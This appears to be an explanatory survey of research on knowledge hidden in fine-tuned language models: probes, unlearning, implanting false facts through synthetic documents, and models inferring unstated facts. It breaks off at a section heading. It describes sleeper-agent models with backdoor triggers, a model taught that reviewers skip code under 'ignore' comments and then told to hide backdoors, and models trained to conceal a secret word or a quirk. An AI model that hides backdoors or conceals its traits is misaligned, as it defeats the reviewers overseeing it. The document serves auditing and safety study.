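# Knowledge and Beliefs That Fine-Tuned Models Hold but Do Not Ordinarily Express

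## What does it mean for a model to know something it does not say?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks one token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, repeating these steps to build an answer. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, which is called pretraining. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a pretrained model into a chat assistant, or to adapt an assistant to legal or medical work.

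Fine-tuning can also leave a model with facts, beliefs or leftover knowledge that ordinary conversation does not reveal. Researchers who look for such content usually have a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, and most of their methods compare the two copies. The earlier copy is called the base model, even if it is already a finished chat assistant.

### From weights to text

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and there are billions of them. They stay fixed while the model runs. Activations are the numbers that the model computes from a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer holds one vector of activations for each token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research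 on model internals, write the vector after layer ℓ as a running sum:

h(ℓ) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)]

Here h(0) is the starting vector for the token, Attn(k) is what layer k adds after collecting information from other positions, and MLP(k) is what it adds by processing each position alone. Because each layer adds to the sum and passes it on, information from an early layer can still be present near the last layer, even if it is irrelevant to the next token.

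After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and scales them to add up to one, which gives the next-token probabilities. Sampling then picks a single token, which discards nearly all the information in that distribution. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of "cake" at some position from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Its logit has risen by about 4.6 relative to the others, which is a big change, but someone who reads a hundred sampled answers will almost certainly not see "cake" at that position.

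Fine-tuning changes the weights, either all of them or a restricted part. The most common restricted method is low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced on the hypothesis that the change a task requires in a weight matrix has a simple structure. The method leaves the original matrix W₀ unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it to give W₀ + BA. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension (the "rank") of 16, B and A together contain 131,072, which is under 1% of that. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which B starts at zero, so the add-on initially contributes nothing, and BA is merged into the original weights after training, so the model runs no slower than before. As long as the add-on remains separate, a researcher has the whole effect of the fine-tuning in one small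 file and can switch it off. After merging, the researcher needs the base model's weights to recover the add-on by subtraction.

### Three ways for content to stay out of sight

In the simplest case, a model does not say what it knows because nobody asks. The models examined in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) include some that learned false facts about baking cakes from synthetic documents, which are generated texts that all treat a chosen claim as true. Someone asking such a model about tax law would not normally encounter these false facts. Nothing holds them back, and a question about baking might well bring them out, but an auditor who does not know that the subject is baking would have to find it among all the topics they could ask about.

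A model can also know something that follows only from combining things it learned separately. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place labelled "City 50337", which was Paris. Each such place had some 5,000 examples, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 km away. No example named the place, so a reviewer searching the training examples for "Paris" would have found nothing to remove. Afterwards, the model identified City 50337 as Paris and correctly answered questions about its country and food more often than a baseline that controlled for lucky guesses, though the ability was unreliable across tasks.

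Training can also suppress content. In 2023 Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, to unlearn the Harry Potter books. The model's grade for continuing passages from the books fell by 77%. Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, then asked the same model trivia questions. It did about as well as the original, and slightly better on short-answer questions. The 77% drop was in the same kind of output that the training had targeted. This was an early method on a small model, so it is weak evidence about later attempts, but it shows that two reasonable tests of whether a model still knows something can give very different results.

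These cases can overlap. If a developer trained a model to avoid a topic about which the model had also drawn its own inferences, an auditor would face all the difficulties at once.

### Reading activations with a probe

A model's activations might contain information that its answers do not show. The standard way to check is with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes an activation vector as input. To build a probe for truth, a researcher runs the model on many statements labeled true or false, records the activations at some layer, and fits a direction w such that vectors from true statements lie further along w than vectors from false ones. The probe then scores new statements by how far along w their activations fall.

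A probe can score highly because the activations encode the information or because the probe is flexible enough to learn almost any labelling. Barez and colleagues describe one safeguard, which is to fit the same kind of probe to random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. If a probe gets 90% on the real labels and 85% on random ones, its score mostly reflects its own ability to fit labels. Researchers prefer linear probes because of the same concern. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports from earlier work that a complex probe may infer features that the network never uses.

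Even a well-controlled linear probe shows only that information can be decoded from a model's activations, not that the model uses it. For example, in *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models a scene and asked a yes-or-no question about one object in it. Probes on the activations could recover nearly everything about the scene with close to perfect accuracy, including the number of other objects in the background, which was irrelevant to the question.

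To find out whether a model uses what a probe decodes, one has to intervene. Amnesic probing deletes the component of the activation along the probe's direction,

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

and lets the model carry on from h′. If the behaviour in question gets worse, the model was relying on something in that direction. If nothing happens the result is ambiguous, because the same information may be present elsewhere in the activations, and the deletion may have been incomplete. Another option is to copy the component from a run on one input into a run on a different input, and see whether the output follows it.

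Whether it is enough to decode information from a model's activations depends on the purpose. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year, appears in the prompt. A direction computed from a handful of generic yes-and-no answers about doing something dangerous separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99% (the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random untriggered one). That is enough for an alarm, but similar success with an implanted fact would not show that the model believes it, since the probe might only be detecting the familiarity of a sentence that appeared hundreds of times in its training data.

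### Knowledge as a score

Here, "knows" and "believes" refer to measurable dispositions and imply nothing about understanding or experience. A model knows a fact to the extent that some specified procedure elicits it. "Believes" is the more natural word for false claims, and it covers behavior such as applying the claim in related tasks and maintaining it when challenged.

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer the most exact version of the idea. For a given question, take a set of plausible answers, some right and some wrong, and choose a way of scoring them. The model's knowledge is

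K = (pairs in which the right answer outscores the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

K is therefore always defined for a model and a scoring method together. Methods that use only the model's token probabilities measure external knowledge, and methods that may use its activations measure internal knowledge. A model has what the study calls hidden knowledge when its internal score is higher than every external score by a significant margin.

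One of its examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?", put to Google's Gemma 2 9B. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. There are six candidate answers, two right and four wrong, which make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking the candidates by how likely the model is to write them puts the right answer first in three pairs, with "BMW" far ahead of the other candidates at a probability of 0.76. Ranking them by the probability that the model replies "True" when shown each one puts the right answer first in five pairs. A linear probe trained on other questions does so in all eight. The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 sampled answers.

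Across three open models and about 1,700 questions, the probe always beat the best external method, by an average relative margin of 40%. The margin was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced the correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

These are facts from pretraining, and nobody had trained the models to withhold them. Anyone who finds decodable but unspoken knowledge in a fine-tuned model should therefore check whether the base model has the same gap. The size of the gap also depends on which external method is used. Asking for a true-or-false judgement beat the other external methods in every setting and largely explains why Llama's gap is small, so some knowledge that seems hidden would show up if the model were asked differently. The probe also had its own training set, while the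 raw output probabilities did not. Finally, K does not test related facts. A model could score a perfect 1 on the capital of France and still fail to place Paris in France. This omission is serious if K is used to test belief, but tolerable if it is used to test recall.

### Where to compare, and what access it takes

A researcher can compare a fine-tuned model with its base model at several levels, depending on how much access they have to the models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of access, using terms from software testing: black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs), grey-box access (a limited view of the inner workings, such as sampling probabilities or some activations) and white-box access (full access, including the weights and the ability to fine-tune).

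| Level | What one looks at | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled answers | Text that each model writes in reply to the same prompts | Black-box |
| Next-token probabilities | The two models' logits or probabilities on the same text | Grey-box |
| Activations | The two models' vectors at the same layer and token position | Grey-box if the provider exposes them, otherwise white-box |
| Weights | The difference between the two sets of matrices | White-box |
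| Self-report | The fine-tuned model's own description of what it learned | Black-box if one only asks, white-box if one trains an add-on for the purpose |

Weights are the most powerful form of access, because anyone who has them can compute everything else in the table. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) ranks weights above log-probabilities and log-probabilities above black-box queries. More powerful access does not necessarily mean finding more, because the difference between two sets of weights is millions or billions of unlabeled numbers, and turning them into a statement such as "this model has false beliefs about cake" takes further work.

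*Diff Mining* (2026) subtracts the base model's logit for each token from the fine-tuned model's, over many passages, and ranks the tokens that fine-tuning has promoted. Neither model has to generate text. Activations can be subtracted in the same way, and the difference can be informative even where the prompt is not. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied a system that puts activations into words to "Taboo" models, which researchers had trained to keep a secret word and only hint at it. These are model organisms, models deliberately given a property so that methods can be tested on them. For most of them, the system named the word from the difference in activations, often at tokens that come before any user's question, without the fine-tuned model generating any output.

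Differences in activations need the same caution as probe results. Detecting a feature in the fine-tuned model but not in the base model does not prove that the fine-tuned model uses it, as Barez and colleagues point out. It also does not prove that the base model lacked the feature, because fine-tuning may only have changed the direction that represents it.

Unlike the other methods, self-report does not require the base model, though a researcher would still want to ask the base model the same question to see what it guesses. The case for self-report rests on what Barez and colleagues call the privileged access hypothesis, which holds that a model interpreting itself can, with the right elicitation, access internal variables that outside observation does not reliably recover. They list this hypothesis among the field's unproven assumptions.

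In the image experiment, Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the two logits for "Yes" and "No" carried little information except about things that affected the answer, such as noise in the picture. When they gave the probes more of the top logits, the probes could also recover details that nobody had asked about, such as the material and size of the object in question. The top logits did about as well on these details as similarly sized projections of the activations, but worse on the background. Many commercial interfaces expose the top 20 logits. These results concern information a model extracts from an image, and facts in the weights could behave differently, but they suggest that the gap between sampled text and probabilities may be as important as the gap between probabilities and internals.

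Outside evaluators often cannot even compare a fine-tuned model with its base model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators of the leading companies' models often have only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning included. To make the comparison, they would also need the same level of access to the base model, which for a commercial system may be a version the developer never released.

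## How does fine-tuning on synthetic documents implant a false fact?

Researchers have trained several language models to say that cakes bake at 450°F, when most bake at about 350°F, using a method called synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). One language model writes thousands of synthetic documents, and another trains on them as if they were extra pretraining data. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the procedure that later studies build on, working mostly with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, then varied its components one at a time to find out which matter.

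Researchers may implant a false fact to create a model organism with particular beliefs about its situation, or to overwrite dangerous knowledge with harmless errors. Wang and colleagues also tried using one to make backdoors easier to find. They taught a model that human reviewers always skip code below an "ignore" comment, then instructed it to hide backdoors in the code it wrote. The model sometimes added such comments, which a real reviewer could search for, though stating the claim in the prompt worked too.

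### Writing the documents

The process starts with a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the claim is true. The context for the cake fact covers the oven and also describes professional bakers using frozen butter and adding olive oil, vinegar and boiling water to their batter. These details settle questions that the claim alone leaves open. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the documents would have to agree on whether the Earth's year has a different length.

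A language model then expands the context into a corpus:

1. It condenses the context into key facts, such as the 450°F standard.
2. For each key fact, it lists types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers.
3. It turns each type into specific ideas, for instance a chapter for trainee pastry chefs.
4. It writes several documents for each idea.
5. It critiques and revises each document, removing leftovers such as "[Name Here]" and any statement of the true fact.

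Slocum and colleagues' documents average about 500 tokens, so a corpus of 40,000 documents contains about 20 million tokens. Generating a corpus that size cost them about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and would cost $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. The documents state the false fact emphatically. In one, written as a chat, a user planning a course for apprentice chefs asks for reading on baking temperatures. The reply says professional bakers universally recognize 450°F as the standard, credits that temperature with a perfect dark crust, and lists a well-known textbook in support.

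### Keeping the fact quiet

Slocum and colleagues mostly trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, using LoRA with rank 64. When they trained on the synthetic documents alone, the model brought up the implanted subject where it did not belong. In one example, the model mentioned Relyvrio, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. The implanted false fact was that a US drug-approval committee had unanimously backed the drug.

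If every training text concerns the same subject, a model can lower its training loss by expecting that subject everywhere. Slocum and colleagues counter this in two ways. They mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages, and they put the same short tag at the start of every synthetic document but leave the tag out of the loss. For a document with tokens x₁ … x_T, the loss is

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

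where mₜ is 0 for the tokens of the tag and 1 for all others. The model therefore reads the tag without learning to write it. Because the tag comes before every synthetic document and never before a web page, the model can learn to expect baking after the tag and not elsewhere. Users' questions do not contain the tag, so the model has no particular reason to talk about cake.

The fact plausibly survives without the tag because the words just before a number, such as "preheat the oven to", are enough to predict it, whereas at the start of a text the tag is the only clue that the text will be about cakes. Slocum and colleagues found that combining the tag with web pages had little effect on how strongly the model believed the fact. The model still gives 450°F when asked about baking, but shows no sign of the fact in most other conversations.

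Both parts are necessary. Without the web pages, the model mentioned the subject more often. When the tag counted towards the loss, belief in the fact weakened, especially on harder tests. Even after the full recipe, the model brings up the subject somewhat more than its base model does, and Slocum and colleagues warn that this can make it artificially easy to find what is hidden in a model organism. Finding the cake fact in a model trained on the documents alone is therefore an easier test of a method than finding it after the full recipe.

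### What makes a fact take hold

To compare the effects of consistency and realism, Slocum and colleagues started with documents that contradicted the universe context, stated its claims vaguely and contained obvious placeholders. They had Claude revise the documents with a different aim each time. Belief rose substantially when the revisions made the documents agree with the context or state its claims more directly. Making the documents more realistic had much less effect.

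A correction by Wang and colleagues supports this conclusion. They first reported that the revision step drastically improved the method. In June 2025 they disclosed that a bug had kept the universe context from the model writing the first drafts, so some drafts were inconsistent. After they fixed the bug, revision gave a more modest benefit.

Changing the apparent authority of the sources also made little difference. Slocum and colleagues replaced the invented people and institutions in the documents with famous ones or other believable inventions, or removed them entirely. Rewriting technical language in lay terms lowered belief on some tests. They also put a warning at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This warning, and a longer one that listed the false claims, reduced belief only in the least plausible facts, including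 the cake fact. When asked directly, the models easily recognized that such documents were untrustworthy, but this did little to stop them from learning the contents.

Slocum and colleagues did block the learning in one case, by training a model on chats whose system prompt stated that the facts were false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the prompt for testing, the model did not believe the facts. They suspect that this kind of training changes how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

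Repetition is enough to teach a model to state a false fact, but the model needs varied documents to learn to use the fact in other work. Slocum and colleagues kept the corpus at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them, down to a single prompt that produced only paraphrases of the universe context. Variety barely changed the answers to direct questions, but it helped greatly on tasks where the fact matters indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Wang and colleagues had found that a million tokens of paraphrase did about as well as a million tokens of documents. The two results are compatible, because Wang and colleagues' test showed the model both versions of the facts and asked which was more likely.

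Models usually come to believe a false fact after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though implausible facts need more. For plausible facts, several passes over a small corpus work as well as one pass over a large one. But the number of distinct documents does matter for the claim about "ignore" comments, which Slocum and colleagues class as implausible. With the same amount of training, 80% of open-ended answers agreed with the claim when they used 40,000 distinct documents, but only 50% did when they used 2,000.

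The probability that the base model assigns to a false fact is the best available predictor of how successfully fine-tuning will implant it. Slocum and colleagues gave the base model multiple-choice questions about 24 false facts, and the probability it assigned to the false options explained about 60% of the variance between facts on most of their measures of belief. The base model's ratings of each claim's plausibility were a weaker predictor.

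The change to the weights that implants a false fact can be very simple. A rank-1 LoRA adapter did much worse than one with the usual rank of 64 after one pass through the documents, but it implanted the facts strongly after ten passes.

### Prompts and direct edits

The simplest alternative is to put the false claim in the prompt. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the one that worked best. The prompted model used the fact in related tasks but often stopped affirming it when challenged. Wang and colleagues instead pasted in the universe context, which matched or beat SDF for plausible facts but did much worse for implausible ones. Prompting also leaves the weights unchanged, so its effect ends when the prompt is removed.

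A second alternative is to edit the weights directly. AlphaEdit, the editing algorithm that Slocum and colleagues tested, treats a layer of the model as a lookup table that links a subject to its attributes. The researcher writes the edit as a substitution: "The optimal temperature for cake baking is 350°F → 450°F". AlphaEdit finds a layer that holds the existing fact, takes the activation k at the subject's last token as the key, and works out the value v that would lead to the new answer. It then searches for a change Δ to the layer's weight matrix W such that

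(W + Δ)k ≈ v, while Δk′ ≈ 0

for activations k′ recorded on 20,000 passages from Wikipedia. The second condition is there to protect the rest of the model's knowledge.

Model editing suits a single association better than a story. Slocum and colleagues split each universe context into one-sentence edits, which often implanted one aspect of the fact without producing a coherent belief. A sentence such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" does not identify the amendment, but adding words to identify it changes the edit's key, the activation at the subject's last token, because that activation carries information about everything before it. Supplying many differently worded edits for each claim did not reliably help.

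### Damage to other beliefs

Wang and colleagues found that synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) had little effect on how Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B scored on ordinary benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini's scores fell a lot, which they attribute to OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where they had to train on the documents as chat replies.

SDF can also cause damage that the benchmarks miss. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that it can make a model treat fictional and invented things as real even when its training documents never mentioned them, which they call reality drift. They measured it by giving models prompts such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" (Tavoxidine is a made-up name) and comparing the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. Their main models had learned behavioral quirks from synthetic documents,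 such as a special concern for animal welfare. After this training, Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, gave Harry Potter on average a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%.

Truth probes on the activations also found a smaller gap between real and made-up things. The gap in next-token probabilities had shrunk because made-up things looked more real, but the gap in probe scores shrank mainly because real things looked less real. On Qwen, the probe scores for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while those for made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%.

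The models' preferences also became less consistent. Nutter and colleagues had models choose between pairs drawn from 500 items and fitted a probability P(x ≻ y) that the model prefers x to y. They measured decisiveness as the average of |2P(x ≻ y) − 1| over all pairs, which is 0 if every choice is equally likely to go either way and 1 if every choice is certain. Decisiveness fell by about half on Qwen.

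Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found the same confusion between real and invented things in models that had each learned a single false fact, although scores on three capability benchmarks did not change beyond noise. As an alternative, they trained one model to accept any claim in a special part of its prompt, and it still mostly distinguished real things from invented ones. They cite Højmark and Scheurer (2026) as further evidence that SDF can degrade a model in ways unrelated to the implanted fact. However, the LessWrong post *what happens when you train models on false facts* reports that control beliefs in Llama-3 8B stayed largely stable compared with other categories.

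The damage also depends on the training recipe. When Nutter and colleagues added the masked tag, the average probability that fictional things were real fell from 51.7% to 25.7%, and for made-up things it fell from 58.8% to 27.7%. Those figures are still high for things that do not exist, and the tag also weakened the trained behavior by about 13 points. Their larger estimates of the damage therefore apply to SDF without the tag and probably overstate the damage from Slocum and colleagues' recipe.

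### Transferring a belief to another checkpoint

Nutter and colleagues suspect that the damage comes from applying SDF to a finished chat model, where it interferes with the training that made the model coherent. The alternative is to train on the documents earlier, between pretraining and chat training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using synthetic documents about the specification for how a model should behave. But every change to the documents then requires repeating the chat training, which is slow and expensive.

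Nutter and colleagues propose a shortcut that they call grafting. They train on the documents starting from the pretrained checkpoint, with weights θ_pre, and keep the resulting change Δ. They then add Δ to the finished chat model, with weights θ_chat:

θ_chat + Δ = θ_pre + Δ + (θ_chat − θ_pre).

The right-hand side is the sum of the pretrained model, the new belief, and the chat training the developer has already done. This only approximates the slow route, because chat training that started from θ_pre + Δ might have changed the weights differently.

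The table gives averages over four implanted quirks, on a scale of 0 to 100. The gap is the difference between the probability that real things are real and the probability that made-up things are real.

| Model | Measure | Original chat model | SDF on the chat model | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Belief in things the documents invented | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Gap between real and made-up things | 87.4 | 31.4 | 69.7 |
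| Qwen3-14B | Decisiveness of preferences | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Trained behavior, as scored by a judge model | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Belief in things the documents invented | 38.5 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Gap between real and made-up things | 78.0 | 22.6 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Decisiveness of preferences | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Trained behavior, as scored by a judge model | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |

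Grafting transfers the beliefs fully and avoids much of the damage, but it transfers the behavior less well, especially on Llama. Most of that shortfall disappeared after a second stage of training on chat transcripts, which taught the models to conceal the quirk and included some examples of it.

For plain false facts, the trade-off was milder. Across five claims on Qwen3-14B, grafting scored 82 for implanted belief, compared with 93 for ordinary SDF, and avoided 73% of the reality drift on made-up things. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model with 284 billion parameters, it avoided only 37% of the drift, in a test with one quirk and one training run. Grafting also makes a belief easy to reuse. The OLMo 3 developers released checkpoints from each stage of training, so Nutter and colleagues could add the same Δ to every later checkpoint without retraining.

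## How can a model learn a fact that no training example states?

Synthetic documents implant a fact by repeating it thousands of times, but fine-tuning can also teach a model a fact that none of its training examples states. For example, GPT-3.5 worked out that "City 50337" was Paris. *Connecting the Dots* calls this inductive out-of-context reasoning. It is out of context because the evidence is in the training data, not the prompt, and inductive because the model must combine many observations to infer the fact.

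In every test in the study, the researchers pick a hidden fact z and generate training documents d₁, …, dₙ by a process φ_T(z) that depends on z. After fine-tuning the model, they ask it questions generated by a different process φ_E(z), and these look nothing like the training documents. The model sees no training examples in the prompt and is not allowed to write out its reasoning, so it should do well only if fine-tuning taught it z.

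### Working out a city from its distances

GPT-3.5 learned City 50337 together with four other codes, which stood for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The training examples were short chats. In one, the user asks for the distance between Santiago and City 50337, and the assistant replies "11,800 kilometers". In another, the user asks for a compass direction, and the assistant replies that City 50337 is north of Kinshasa.

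A distance from Santiago places the city on a circle around Santiago. A second distance, from Sydney, narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third distance or a direction picks one of them. The researchers made the distances less exact by adding a random error of up to 200 km to each, converting half of them to miles and rounding to the nearest hundred, so that the model could not match an exact figure memorized in pretraining. For each code, they used 500 known cities and wrote a distance question and a direction question for each city, in five phrasings.

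The fine-tuned models learned the training task well. For distant cities that were not in the training data, their estimates were typically off by 283 km. They could also answer new kinds of question. When asked which city a code stood for, they named the right one 56% of the time on average, not counting refusals. When asked to choose a common local food from five dishes, four of them from nearby countries, they put 57% of the probability on the right one, compared with 20% for guessing. To answer the food question, a model has to get from the code to a country and from the country to a dish without writing out the steps.

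A model that often answers "Paris" regardless of the question could get City 50337 right without having learned anything. So for open-ended questions, the researchers measured how often the model gave the same answer for the other codes. For multiple-choice questions, they compared its answers with those of the model before fine-tuning. Models also tend to pick the country in the middle of a group of neighbors, so for Paris the researchers listed Belgium's neighbors as options instead of France's.

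Every training example and test question had a system prompt describing the assistant as an employee of a GPS company that encodes real cities, with access to their names, so the model did not have to work out that the codes stood for cities. The researchers also used only famous cities, because GPT-3.5 would otherwise settle on a more familiar one. When the hidden city was Ankara, it answered Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities in the training data. The 56% figure therefore applies to cities the model was already inclined to guess. Accuracy also fell for distances under 2,000 km, probably because the model had trouble giving distances shorter than any in its training data. These included the distance from the coded city to itself, so a model that correctly names Paris may still misjudge how far City 50337 is from Paris.

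### Coins, functions and parities

The other four tasks vary the kind of hidden fact and how much evidence each example contains.

| Task | Training examples | Hidden fact | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single flips of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Weak, but probabilities shifted with the true bias |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name | The function, such as x − 1 | Correct definitions for most simple functions |
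| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, though above the baseline |
| Parity | Whether a sum of named variables is odd | Each variable's value, 0 or 1 | 80% average probability on the right value |

In the coins task, half of the models trained on coins with a 70% bias towards heads or tails, and the other half on coins with an 80% bias. Each example reports one flip, so a model has to combine many examples to distinguish the two biases. The share of heads in n flips has a standard error of about √(0.75 × 0.25 / n), and each bias is 0.05 from their midpoint. To choose the right bias 90% of the time, that 0.05 has to be about 1.28 standard errors, so n ≈ 123. The study's exact calculation gives 122.

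When asked whether the bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, but the models trained on the 0.8 coins preferred it more strongly. From the probabilities alone, the researchers could tell which bias a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models' most likely answers would not have revealed this difference. Models trained on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time gave heads a probability above 90% on the training task, and the researchers do not know why.

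In the functions task, GPT-3.5 learned 19 functions, each with a random six-letter name, from examples of their outputs for inputs such as −75. It could then write many of them as Python code and find an input that would produce a given output, although it had only seen inputs followed by outputs. Models often cannot recall a stored fact in the reverse direction, but they already know how to invert simple arithmetic. GPT-3.5 gave the correct definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead. It also struggled with functions that combine multiplication and addition. A separate set of models learned to define functions such as x + 883, so familiarity with common functions does not fully explain the successes.

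Combining two hidden functions was harder still. The researchers trained the model on such combinations for eight functions and then tested it on others. It beat the baseline by 6% at applying one function to the output of another and by 20% at adding or subtracting their outputs.

Names may help by giving the model something to attach the fact to. To test this, the researchers removed the names in the mixture task, where each example contains three inputs and outputs from one of two functions. The models learned the training task almost perfectly. When they had to pick the two functions from a list of five, their accuracy was low but above the baseline. Results improved when the researchers put a training-style prompt with the outputs blanked out before the question, so part of the difficulty was giving the model the right context.

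Parity is hard for a different reason. Changing one variable in a sum from 0 to 1 changes whether the sum is odd, so knowing all but one of the variables does not help predict the answer. GPT-3.5 still learned the values of eight variables from 32,000 examples with four to six terms each. Llama 3 also beat the baseline at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. The smaller model was better at stating the values, and the larger one was better at using them in code.

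### Learning from training or from the prompt

The model more likely infers the hidden fact during fine-tuning than by recalling stored training examples when someone asks. The researchers tested this by putting up to 200 relevant training examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been fine-tuned and asking it the same questions. It did worse on average than the fine-tuned models in every task, and it essentially failed on locations, coins and parity. If a model cannot infer the city from examples in its prompt, it probably cannot infer it from memorized examples while answering.

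The comparison is uneven because fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples, far more than the prompts contained. But going from 10 examples in the prompt to 200 brought little or no improvement, so the smaller number is probably not the main reason prompting did worse. The researchers did not let the model reason in writing about the examples, though doing so might have helped a lot. With examples in the prompt, the newer GPT-4o did better than GPT-3.5 on the locations task but still did worse than fine-tuned models.

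GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring unstated facts on all four tasks where researchers fine-tuned both. On coins, mixture and parity, it did no better at the training task, so it inferred more from what it learned. For example, GPT-4 could tell biased coins from fair ones, which GPT-3.5 could not do. This suggests that the ability improves with scale, but OpenAI did not disclose how the two models differ. Neither is close to the current frontier, so success rates from 2024 are probably a poor guide to what the largest models can infer now.

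### Acting on a description

Earlier work tested the related ability to act unprompted on a fact that the training data state. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", with no examples of the chatbots in use. The researchers then gave the model a question in English and asked how Pangolin would reply.

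After training on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 behaved as the described chatbot at most 6% of the time, which was not clearly better than the untrained model's 2%. With 300 paraphrases instead, it did so 17% of the time. Slocum and colleagues found a similar effect with synthetic documents, where variety mattered most when the model had to use a fact in other tasks. Even the smallest models learned to recall the descriptions when asked, but only larger models acted on them. When the prompt named only Pangolin's maker, and the model had to combine two facts from different documents, the best score was 9%.

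These rates make the knowledge look nearly useless, but it had a large effect on later training. The researchers took LLaMA-7B models that had read the descriptions, asked them to write film reviews as Pangolin, and trained them further with a reward for each reply y:

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · is_german(y)

The sentiment score runs from 0 to 1, and is_german(y) is 1 for a German reply and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and did not mention German. Models that had read about Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps and earned an average reward of 9.16. Models trained without the Pangolin descriptions never discovered the reward for German, and their average reward levelled off at about 0.95. A fact that a model seldom acts on can therefore determine what it learns next.

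*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested abduction, or inference to the best explanation, by reversing the task so that the model had to infer from a behavior which chatbot would produce it. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three chatbots, showed them conversations in which the assistant behaved like one of the three, and asked for the assistant's name. After seeing one or more German replies, GPT-4o named Pangolin, the German-speaking chatbot, at least 84% of the time. It gave that name 49% of the time before seeing any replies, so the German examples account for only part of the result. It failed to identify Albatross, which answers yes-or-no questions wrongly, or Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. GPT-4o mini failed on all three.

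The descriptions again made later training more effective. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in rounds on replies with a rising share of words beginning with vowels. The model already trained on the descriptions of Axolotl used such words half the time after four rounds, while a model without that earlier training took seven. But in the last rounds, the first model gave its name as Axolotl less often than before the rounds began, so it is unclear whether its inference that it was Axolotl caused the faster learning.

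One proposed explanation is that the model silently infers the behavior from the replies and then looks up the name. Another is that training placed the name and the description close together in the model's activations, so that one brings up the other. Questions such as "which chatbot would not have written this?" could distinguish the two, since association alone should not be enough to answer them.

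### Why training produces inferences

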